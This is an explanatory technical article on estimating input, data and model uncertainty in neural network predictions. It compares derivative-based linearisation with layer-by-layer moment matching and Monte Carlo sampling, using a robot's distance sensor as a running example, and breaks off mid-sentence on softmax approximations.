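# Input, data and model uncertainty in neural network predictions, and how propagating input noise compares with Monte Carlo sampling

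## Three sources of uncertainty in a network's prediction

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates the error in a model's predictions. A neural network is a function with many parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. Error in its predictions can come from the input measurement, from randomness in the event itself, or from the parameters. Most methods account for the last two but not for measurement error, although engineers often have an estimate of it before they run the network. Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024), in *Unified Uncertainties*, called the input an overlooked source of uncertainty and proposed a method that estimates all three together.

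A robot rolls at half a metre per second toward a pallet. Its distance sensor reads 2.0 m, and the manufacturer gives the sensor's error a standard deviation (a typical size) of 0.1 m. A network turns the reading into a command to brake or carry on. **Input uncertainty** is doubt about the true distance, which may be 1.9 m or 2.1 m. **Data uncertainty**, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that would remain if the distance were known to be exactly 2.0 m and the network were the best possible one. Wheels slip and pallets shift, so one robot may need to brake when another at the same distance does not. **Model uncertainty**, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the network's parameters. If the training data held few readings near 2 m, many parameter settings would fit the data about equally well but give different commands at 2 m.

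A better sensor reduces input uncertainty, and more training data reduces model uncertainty. Data uncertainty cannot be reduced while the inputs stay the same, but an extra input can reduce it, as noted in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers. For example, if a robot also measured floor grip, less of its slipping would be unexplained. More training data does not always remove model uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data from the conditions of use removes the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in another way removes all of it.

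### Notation, and the few statistics needed

Write $x$ for the measured input and $\zeta$ (zeta) for the true one. In the form that Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, use,

$$x = \zeta + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = f_\theta(\zeta) + \varepsilon_y .$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, $\varepsilon_x$ the sensor's error and $\varepsilon_y$ the output noise. In practice, the network computes $f_\theta(x)$ because $\zeta$ is unknown. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) splits a measured input in the same way and notes that data science often neglects the error term.

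The mean of a quantity is its average over many repetitions. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the sensor's 0.1 m corresponds to a variance of 0.01 m². A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution determined by its mean and variance. About 68% of its values fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two. When a network has several inputs, the input covariance $\Sigma_x$ is a table with the variance of each input's error on the diagonal, and the other entries measure how much the errors of two inputs rise and fall together. The output noise has variance $\sigma_y^2$.

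A network that chooses between classes first computes a score for each class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Logits of 1.5 for "brake" and 0.5 for "carry on" give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it lies where the logits are equal, so each probability is 0.5.

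Suppose the robot's network switches from "brake" to "carry on" at 2.05 m. The reading of 2.0 m is on the braking side, but only half a standard deviation from the boundary. If the sensor's error is Gaussian and there is no other information about the distance, the probability that the true distance is beyond the boundary is about 31%. The softmax output does not reflect this probability, and would be the same if the sensor were ten times as precise.

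### How the standard tools estimate data and model uncertainty

For regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class, the usual estimate of data uncertainty comes from a network with two outputs, or heads. Let a second network on the robot predict the time until contact, which at half a metre per second is twice the distance in metres, here 4.0 s. One head gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and the other a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, up to constants,

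$$L = \log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)} .$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the predicted Gaussian assigns to the observed outcome. The first term grows with the variance, and the second grows as the variance shrinks relative to the squared error. With an error of 0.2 s, the loss is −0.6 at a variance of 0.01, −2.2 at 0.04 and −1.2 at 0.25. It is lowest at 0.04, where the variance equals the squared error. Over many examples with similar inputs, the variance head therefore learns to predict a value near their average squared error. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, stressed that the method needs only the ordinary outcomes, not labels for uncertainty.

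In classification, the softmax probabilities express data uncertainty, because a well-fitted network gives substantial probability to both classes where they overlap in the training data. Kendall and Gal also had the network output a variance for each logit. No formula gives the average of the softmax over Gaussian logits, so they drew logit values at random, passed each draw through the softmax and averaged the results. This step is now called sampling softmax.

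Estimating model uncertainty requires several versions of the network. An ensemble is a set of networks, typically five, with the same design and training data but different random starting values. If five networks predict contact after 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 s, the ensemble's prediction is their mean, 4.0 s. The variance between their predictions, 0.05 s² (a standard deviation of 0.22 s), is the estimate of model uncertainty.

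Training five networks is expensive, and there are ways to get varied predictions out of one.

- Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly and switches off a random selection of its units (the small computing elements) each time.
- Monte Carlo DropConnect does the same to individual weights, the parameters that multiply the signals between units. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues used 20 runs for each of these, with a 20% chance of dropping a unit and a 5% chance of dropping a weight.
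- Flipout belongs to the Bayesian neural networks, which store a probability distribution for each weight, usually a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance, and draw new weights for every run. In the basic version all examples in a training batch share one draw, which makes training unstable. Flipout multiplies the random part by random signs that differ from example to example, so the draws within a batch are no longer tied together.

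These tools give different results. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), compares them on a noisy sine curve with training sets of growing size. The uncertainty from ensembles and Flipout fell as data accumulated, as model uncertainty should. The uncertainty from dropout and DropConnect hardly changed, although it did fall in a classification test. Ensembles performed best overall, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) also treats them as the gold standard. So an estimate labelled "model uncertainty" may not behave as the definition requires, and results from one tool may not hold for another.

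### Checking an uncertainty estimate

A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, and so on at every other confidence level. For a network that predicts numbers, the 95% intervals should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

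Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, and even a fairly useless model can have it. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The negative log-likelihood measures more than calibration. For a classifier, it is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the class that occurred, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best average score.

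Neither measure compares the predicted uncertainty with the correct uncertainty, because ordinary datasets do not contain the correct one. Suppose the network predicts contact at 4.0 s with a standard deviation of 0.2 s, and contact occurs at 4.1 s. The mean was off by 0.1 s, but one outcome is not enough to tell whether 0.2 s was the right standard deviation.

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that uncertainties have no ground-truth label at all. According to the more exact 2026 lecture notes, repeated measurements or labels from several people can supply a reference value for data uncertainty, but model uncertainty has none because it depends on the model. For input uncertainty, the sensor's specification may give the right figure at the input, but how much of it should reach the output depends on the true relation between distance and outcome. Outside a simulation, that relation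 is not known in advance and is what the network is supposed to learn.

### Where the noise of one particular input goes missing

Many authors do not treat input noise as a separate source. They count it as data uncertainty, and there is a good mathematical reason for doing so. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, consider an outcome that depends on the reading only through the true input. The law of total variance, which splits a variance into an average of conditional variances and a variance of conditional averages, then gives

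$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \zeta) \mid x\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \zeta] \mid x\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary outcome noise, averaged over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. The second is the extra spread in outcomes because the reading does not determine the true input. With only pairs of readings and outcomes, we can observe only the sum of the two terms, and collecting more pairs will not reduce it.

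Papers therefore use conflicting names for these sources. Kendall and Gal list sensor noise as aleatoric. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, define data uncertainty as the output uncertainty that sensor noise produces, which is nearly the reverse of the definition above. The survey *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) classifies noise from a robot's range sensor as aleatoric, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) does the same with detector noise. Martin and Elster also use "aleatoric" but separate the input part from the output noise. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues accept that input noise is aleatoric in principle but argue that it becomes model uncertainty as it passes through the network. Gillis and Trappenberg regard the whole division as a modelling convention. This seems right because, as *Diagnosing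 Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) notes, the classification depends on what the model receives as input.

The convention has practical consequences, however. In the example of the time until contact, suppose the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 s, or a variance of 0.01 s². The time in seconds is twice the distance in metres, so a sensor standard deviation of 0.1 m becomes 0.2 s in the output. This adds a variance of 0.04 s², for a total of 0.05 s². In fog, the sensor's standard deviation rises to 0.3 m and the total variance to 0.37 s². The variance head of a two-headed network trained on equal numbers of clear and foggy readings, with true distances spread evenly over a wide range, can at best predict the average variance, 0.21 s², at a reading of 2.0 m. That is about four times the correct value in clear weather and little more than half the correct value in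 fog.

A calibration check could easily miss this. If the errors are Gaussian, the network's 95% intervals contain nearly every outcome in clear weather and 86% in fog, or 93% overall.

An ensemble does not fix this problem. All five members receive only the number 2.0, so they disagree by the same amount in sun and in fog. The same is true of dropout, DropConnect and Flipout. Martin and Elster point out more generally that neither the output noise nor the parameter uncertainty covers the uncertainty from observing $x$ instead of $\zeta$.

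Some inputs are exceptions because their noise is visible in the input itself, as in a grainy photograph but not in a single distance reading. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) describes a test with seven levels of added input noise, in which the estimated uncertainty rose with the noise level. In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), noise of 2, 4 and 6% in temperature and load measurements mainly raised the estimate of data uncertainty and left that of model uncertainty fairly steady.

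For inputs of that kind, someone has to supply $\Sigma_x$ along with $x$. Loquercio and colleagues take it from the hardware specification or from tests of the sensor. The network does not take $\Sigma_x$ as an input, so one can either calculate the spread of the output from the spread of the input (propagation) or run the network on many randomly disturbed copies of the reading (input sampling). Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues tried both and reported that propagation kept a more stable decision boundary under heavy noise. This may not be an advantage. At 2.0 m the robot has a 31% chance of being on the other side of the boundary, and a method whose output looks the same whatever the sensor's precision may have lost that information.

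## Propagating input noise with the network's derivatives

The least computationally demanding way to calculate the spread of a network's output is to replace the network with its tangent at the measured input. A linear function turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise, and the new mean and covariance follow from simple algebra. Statisticians call this the delta method, engineers call it first-order Taylor propagation, and machine learning researchers usually call it **linearisation**.

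### From the tangent to the output covariance

Let $\mu$ be the reading, and write the true input as $\mu + \delta$. The unknown error $\delta$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$. For a small error, the first two terms of the Taylor expansion give

$$f(\mu+\delta) \approx f(\mu) + J\delta ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, evaluated at $\mu$. Since $\delta$ averages to zero, the mean of the right-hand side is $f(\mu)$. The deviation from that mean is $J\delta$, and its covariance is the average of $(J\delta)(J\delta)^\top = J\,\delta\delta^\top J^\top$. $J$ is a fixed matrix and the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ is $\Sigma_x$, so

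$$\text{mean} = f(\mu), \qquad \text{covariance} = J\,\Sigma_x J^\top .$$

With one input and one output, the output's standard deviation is the input's multiplied by the absolute value of the slope. This is how the robot's 0.1 m became 0.2 s.

Suppose the robot also measures its speed, and the network has learned that contact time is distance divided by speed. At 2.0 m and 0.5 m/s, the derivatives are 2 s per metre and −8 s per m/s. If the speed sensor has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s and the two errors are independent, the variance of the predicted contact time is $2^2 \times 0.01 + 8^2 \times 0.0004 = 0.066$ s², which gives a standard deviation of 0.26 s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.18 s, because overestimates of distance and speed partly cancel in the ratio.

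With linearisation, the mean output is the network's ordinary prediction. The method therefore adds an error bar to a trained network without changing its predictions or its decision boundary.

### What the tangent leaves out

For $f(x) = x^2$ and a Gaussian input with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the slope at the mean is 2, so linearisation gives an output mean of 1 and a variance of $2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$. The exact mean is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.25$, and the exact variance is $4\mu^2\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^4 = 1.125$. The exact mean is higher because the parabola bends upwards, so a positive input error raises the output by more than an equal negative error lowers it.

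If the input has mean 0 instead, the slope is zero and linearisation gives an output of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. The true output has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

Linearisation can also overestimate the variance. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of $\sin(x)$ with a Gaussian input centred on 0. Linearisation returns the input variance $\sigma^2$ unchanged, while the true output variance is $(1-e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds one half. The two differ by about 1% when $\sigma = 0.1$, but when $\sigma = 2$ linearisation gives a variance of 4 and the true variance is about 0.5.

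Keeping the next Taylor term repairs the mean. That term is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of one output. Its average is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma_x),$$

half the sum of the diagonal entries of $H\Sigma_x$. For $x^2$ the second derivative is 2, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, which is exactly the missing amount. For the robot's ratio with independent errors it is 0.006 s, negligible beside an error bar of 0.26 s.

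### The rule in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has used this rule for decades. Its standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer) describes the GUM's recommended method as a first-order Taylor expansion. In the edition from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), the result of a measurement is $f(\mu)$, the function evaluated at the input estimates. A note adds that when the function is nonlinear it may be better to evaluate it for each set of repeated observations and average the results.

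The main text of the GUM did not mention the correction to the mean, although examples in its annexes applied it. *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)* (Bich, 2025) describes this inconsistency. In one annex example, the height of a column of liquid is measured with a device that may lean slightly, so the height is the reading times the cosine of the tilt. The cosine has zero slope at zero tilt, so the linear approximation gives no uncertainty from the tilt and no correction to the height, just as for $x^2$ at 0. The second-order term lowers the estimated height by a fraction equal to half the tilt variance, or 0.5% for a standard deviation of 0.1 radians.

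The committee draft of the amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the term containing half the second derivative for normally distributed inputs. ISO/IEC published the amendment in July 2026 as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026). According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 747 ISO standards refer to the GUM series.

The uncorrected value can be a better single estimate than the corrected mean. Bich points out that a nonlinear function produces a skewed distribution, whose most probable value may lie closer to the truth than its mean does. In the $x^2$ example with mean 1, the uncorrected value of 1.00 is almost exactly the median output. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the mean, however, so its result will differ from that of linearisation wherever the function bends, even with unlimited samples. Bich notes that the correction removes this difference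 if the terms beyond the second are negligible.

### Kinks instead of curves

The correction does nothing for the logits of ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks, the most common kind. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the logits are piecewise linear in the network's input. Their Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks between pieces, where it doesn't exist, although the softmax probabilities do curve. All the higher Taylor terms of the logits vanish too, which is why Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, considered ReLU well suited to linearisation. However, the Taylor series describes only the piece that contains the reading, and noise can move the input onto another piece.

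Suppose one unit in the robot's network computes how far the pallet is inside a braking distance of 2.05 m, as $\max(0,\ 2.05 - \text{distance})$. The sensor's standard deviation is still 0.1 m.

| Reading | Linearised mean | Exact mean | Linearised st. dev. | Exact st. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| 2.10 m | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.041 |

The noise raises the mean in both rows, although the second derivative at the reading is zero. The unit's output bends only at 2.05 m, so derivatives taken anywhere else do not capture the bend. In the second row the unit is off at the reading, so linearisation gives zero uncertainty, even though there is a 31% chance that the unit should be on.

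For a single unit, the method is accurate when the noise is small compared with the input's distance from the kink. If the input is three standard deviations away, the chance that noise pushes it across is about 0.1%. For a smooth function, the slope must stay nearly constant over the range of the noise.

Titensky and colleagues took their method from the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a moving system such as a vehicle. At each time step the filter predicts the next state, using a linearised model of the motion, and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. They treated the layers of a network as time steps and kept only the prediction:

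$$\Sigma_\ell = F_\ell\,\Sigma_{\ell-1}F_\ell^\top + Q_\ell .$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell$, which for a ReLU layer is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero. The term $Q_\ell$ is meant to represent the model's own error. Without it, the product over the layers is $J\Sigma_x J^\top$ again, by the chain rule.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers of 256 units. For one image of a 9, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the calculated output standard deviations were very close to those from 5,000 noisy copies. The $Q_\ell$ term worked less well, because including it gave almost the same output uncertainty for six different levels of input noise. They estimated $Q_\ell$ from the spread of each layer's values over 10,000 images, which measures how much the images differ rather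 than how wrong the weights are. In a badly trained network with 56% accuracy, some outputs had zero variance whatever the input, because the units feeding them were off.

### What it costs

A forward pass gives $f(\mu)$. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs, which is one row of $J$. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 10 logits therefore needs one forward and ten backward passes. If a network has fewer inputs than outputs, building $J$ column by column takes fewer passes, so the number needed is roughly the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. A network that labels every pixel of a 256 × 256 image would need more than 65,000 passes for the full Jacobian. The full matrix is often unnecessary, because a quantity such as the variance of the difference between two logits takes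 a single backward pass.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) reports running times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Propagating the full covariance increased the time for one pass through the data from 6.3 to 20.8 seconds for a three-layer network, and from 9.9 to 251 seconds for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

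### Why the tangent can be the best Gaussian for one ReLU

Petersen and colleagues proved that linearisation, despite the errors in the table above, is the optimal Gaussian approximation for a single ReLU as measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The proof uses the fact that the ReLU moves all the probability below zero, an amount $p_0$, to exactly zero. A Gaussian with any width has no probability at a single point, so its distance from the true distribution is at least $p_0$. If the unit's input has a positive mean, the tangent leaves the Gaussian unchanged. This Gaussian matches the true distribution above zero, so its distance is exactly $p_0$, and no other Gaussian is closer. If the mean is negative, more than half of the probability is at zero, and the best choice is a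 spike there with no width, which the tangent also gives.

At a reading of 2.10 m, the best answer by total variation is therefore exactly zero with no uncertainty, because that answer is right 69% of the time. Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place, but not how far it is from the right place. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far, which matters for error bars. By that measure, Petersen and colleagues found the tangent better than moment matching (which keeps the mean and variance correct) except very close to the kink.

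The theorem covers one unit. The test on whole networks used classifiers trained on the Iris flower data, which have four inputs, and compared the linearised Gaussian with a million samples. The table gives the fraction of probability that the two distributions share, for networks of different depths and increasing input standard deviations.

| ReLU layers | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 100 |
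|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The linear approximation becomes less accurate as input noise or network depth increases. On ResNet-18, the total variation distance between linearised and sampled class probabilities was 0.0007 at a pixel noise of 0.01 and 0.037 at 0.1.

Petersen and colleagues also report that linearisation beat Monte Carlo estimates from 100 samples. With four ReLU layers and noise of 0.1, their main text gives sampling a score of 0.81, but their appendix lists that score for 5 samples and 0.95 for 100. Even 1,000 samples score only 0.95, against 0.98 for linearisation, because they summarised the samples by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. That Gaussian is not necessarily the closest one to the true distribution in total variation,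 whereas the samples themselves would converge on the true distribution. With a single ReLU layer and noise of 10, sampling does better, and 100 samples score 0.91 against 0.86 for linearisation.

### Large noise

Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about large perturbations. They used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, and took the tangent at the mean input. Their networks had 1, 5 or 20 layers of 64 units and learned to map one function to another:

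$$g(y) = \int_{-1}^{1} \big( f(x)\,y + f(x)f'(x)\sin(\pi y^2)\cos x \big)\,dx .$$

Each function was represented by its values at 31 points. Independent noise, uniform between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, was added to every input value, and the calculated output distributions were compared with those from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs.

At $\beta = 0.1$ the calculated and sampled curves agreed closely. From $\beta = 1$ the sampled distributions became slightly lopsided, with heavier tails in places. For $\beta = 1.5$ Diamzon and Venturi tabulate the correlations between five of the outputs. Six of the ten correlations agree to two decimal places, and the largest error is 0.05 (−0.82 calculated, −0.77 sampled). All four that disagree involve the output at $y = 0$, where the formula gives zero for every input, so the network's output is only training error. Correlations don't show whether the error bars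 are the right size, because they stay the same if every standard deviation is wrong by the same factor. Diamzon and Venturi describe the means and variances as highly accurate too, but give no figures for them.

Their explanation is that a unit contributes an error only when the noise pushes it across its kink, and that many such errors tend to cancel. This is plausible for a wide network in which no single unit matters much. They also found that the error shrank with depth, the opposite of the trend in the Iris networks. But their error formula includes only the error added by the last layer, not the errors carried forward from earlier layers, so this finding is weak evidence about depth. The test problem is also only mildly nonlinear, with one part linear in the input function and the other quadratic.

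*Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (Ji, Ren and Law, 2019) likewise found a nearly linear response in a digit classifier with smooth units. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 20 or 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed the output mainly along one direction of the input. At a standard deviation of 50, they needed two directions, and the scatter around the fitted curve was larger.

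Linearisation is less accurate for more strongly nonlinear networks. Kuang and Lin compared it with their exact form of moment matching on 36 kinds of random network, measuring the mismatch in mean and covariance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. At large noise, the divergence for linearisation was a median of about 340 times that for moment matching. At small noise, moment matching was also closer in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result. Their theory predicts this advantage for smooth activation functions. Halving the noise cuts the error of moment matching to about a sixteenth, but that of linearisation only to about a quarter, because linearisation omits the correction to the mean.

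## Propagating means and variances layer by layer

Linearisation replaces the whole network with one tangent. **Moment matching** makes a separate approximation at each layer instead. Another name for it is assumed density filtering, because it assumes a Gaussian density after every step. The algorithm carries a mean vector and a covariance matrix through the network:

1. Start with the reading $\mu$ and the input covariance $\Sigma$.
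2. Apply the layer's weights $A$ and biases $b$. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. This step is exact.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance after the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. For several common activation functions, there are formulas that are exact if the units' inputs are Gaussian.
4. Treat the result as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and repeat from step 2 for the next layer.

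Only step 4 introduces an error. If the sensor noise is Gaussian, the first hidden layer receives Gaussian inputs, so the output mean and covariance are exact for a network with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, they are approximate.

### The ReLU formulas

Let the input to a ReLU be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The output $X$ then has

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}[X^2] = \mu\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma) + (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

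and its variance is $\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2$. Here $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $t$, so $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is the probability that the unit is on. The formulas are old, and Kuang and Lin trace them back to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999.

For a standard Gaussian input, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, with $\phi(0) = 0.399$ and $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. The output mean is 0.399, the mean square is 0.5, and the variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. Linearisation around the input mean is undefined here because the ReLU has no derivative at zero.

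This output is far from Gaussian. Half of its probability is at exactly zero and the rest is above zero, whereas a Gaussian with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 has 25% of its probability below zero. Suppose a second ReLU follows directly. A ReLU leaves zero and positive values unchanged, so the true mean and variance are still 0.399 and 0.341. Moment matching gives 0.485 and 0.215, because it applies the second ReLU to the Gaussian and sets that Gaussian's negative values to zero.

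In most networks the error is smaller, because each unit sums the outputs of many others, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is usually close to Gaussian. The Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is the closest Gaussian to the true distribution by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This does not conflict with Petersen and colleagues' proof that the tangent is optimal for one ReLU, because they used total variation distance.

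### What happens without the covariances

A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 variances and 499,500 covariances. Many earlier methods kept only the variances. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $w_i$ and input variances $\sigma_i^2$, these methods calculate its variance as $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$, which is correct only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Units in the same layer are usually correlated because they all depend on the same noisy network input.

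Kuang and Lin show how large the error can be, using a network that averages $m$ identical units. Each unit copies an input $X$ with variance 1, so the average is also $X$, with variance 1. The variance-only method adds $m$ terms of $1/m^2$ and gets a variance of $1/m$. With 100 units, it gives a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

The variance-only method can also overestimate variance. If two units are identical, each with variance 1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a variance of 2. A classifier's decision depends on differences between logits, so ignoring covariances can make the decision look more or less secure than it is.

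Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, measured the effect in image classifiers by comparing variance-only propagation with 1,000 noisy copies of each image. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the calculated standard deviation of the logits was between 0.63 and 0.79 of the sampled one at three noise levels. In a network with nine convolutional layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the calculated standard deviation was correct after the first layer but only 0.07 of the sampled value at the end. Shekhovtsov and colleagues attribute most of the underestimate to the convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values whose errors tend to rise and fall together.

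The means were more accurate. At the highest noise level in LeNet, the mean logits from moment matching differed from the sampled means by 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.6 for the logits from an ordinary forward pass. In the deeper network, the differences were 1.4 and 2.6, so the means from moment matching were poor there too.

### Exact formulas for the covariances

To keep the covariances, step 3 requires the average product of every pair of activations. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) expresses this average as an infinite series for several activation functions, including the ReLU. Each function requires its own terms, derived by hand, and in practice the series has to stop after a few of them. Two papers from 2026 replaced the series with closed formulas.

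Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Their general formula contains the probability that both units are on, which is a two-dimensional Gaussian integral. If both units' inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, it simplifies to

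$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\pi} + \rho\left(\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}\right).$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, the expected product of the outputs is 0.304. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.159, leaves a covariance of 0.145, so the outputs have a correlation of 0.43. For $\rho = -0.5$, the output correlation is −0.31. Negative correlations shrink more because units that move in opposite directions are rarely on at the same time.

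Thompson and McCrory checked their formulas on a network with 12 hidden units that predicts the health of lithium-ion batteries from two electrical measurements. Over 40 test cases, the typical difference between the calculated mean and a Monte Carlo estimate was 0.0022 with 1,000 samples and 0.00007 with a million. The difference fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error does. An error in the formulas would have left a difference that more samples could not remove.

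Kuang and Lin derive the same ReLU covariance by another route and apply it in networks of any depth. They also cover four other activation functions. For a Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$, the output means are:

| Activation | Function | Output mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviside | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise 0 | $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{\nu})$ |
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | $\sqrt{\nu}\,\phi(\mu/\sqrt{\nu}) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{\nu})$ |
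| Probit | $2\Phi(x)-1$ | $2\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\nu})-1$ |
| GeLU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\,\phi\big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\big)+\mu\,\Phi\big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\big)$ |
| Sine | $\sin x$ | $e^{-\nu/2}\sin\mu$ |

The derivation uses Stein's identity, which for two jointly Gaussian variables gives $\mathrm{Cov}(f(X_1), X_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mathbb{E}[f'(X_1)]$. Applying it repeatedly reduces the covariance of two GeLU outputs to standard Gaussian integrals. The ReLU and Heaviside formulas then follow as limits, because the smooth GeLU and probit functions approach the ReLU and the Heaviside step when their inputs are rescaled.

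The ReLU result is less novel than those for the other functions because, as Kuang and Lin note, Muthén's 1990 paper on censored normal variables offers another way to derive its mean and covariance. Kuang and Lin's results are exact, except that their program evaluates the two-dimensional Gaussian integral numerically because it has no elementary formula.

Their formulas also apply to residual layers, which add a linear copy of the layer's input to the activation. The two parts are correlated, so the output variance is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. For the layer $x + \max(0,x)$ and a standard Gaussian input, the variances of the parts are 1 and 0.341. By Stein's identity, their covariance is the probability that $x$ is positive, 0.5. The output variance is $1 + 0.341 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.341$, and leaving out the covariance would give 1.341. ResNet-18 and most other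 modern image networks use residual connections.

### From logits to class probabilities

There is no such formula for softmax or for attention, which uses softmax inside language models. Kuang and Lin list both as open problems. Exact moment matching in a classifier therefore stops at the logits.

Shekhovtsov and colleagues had offered two approximations for the average softmax output. With two classes, independent logits with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$, the better one is

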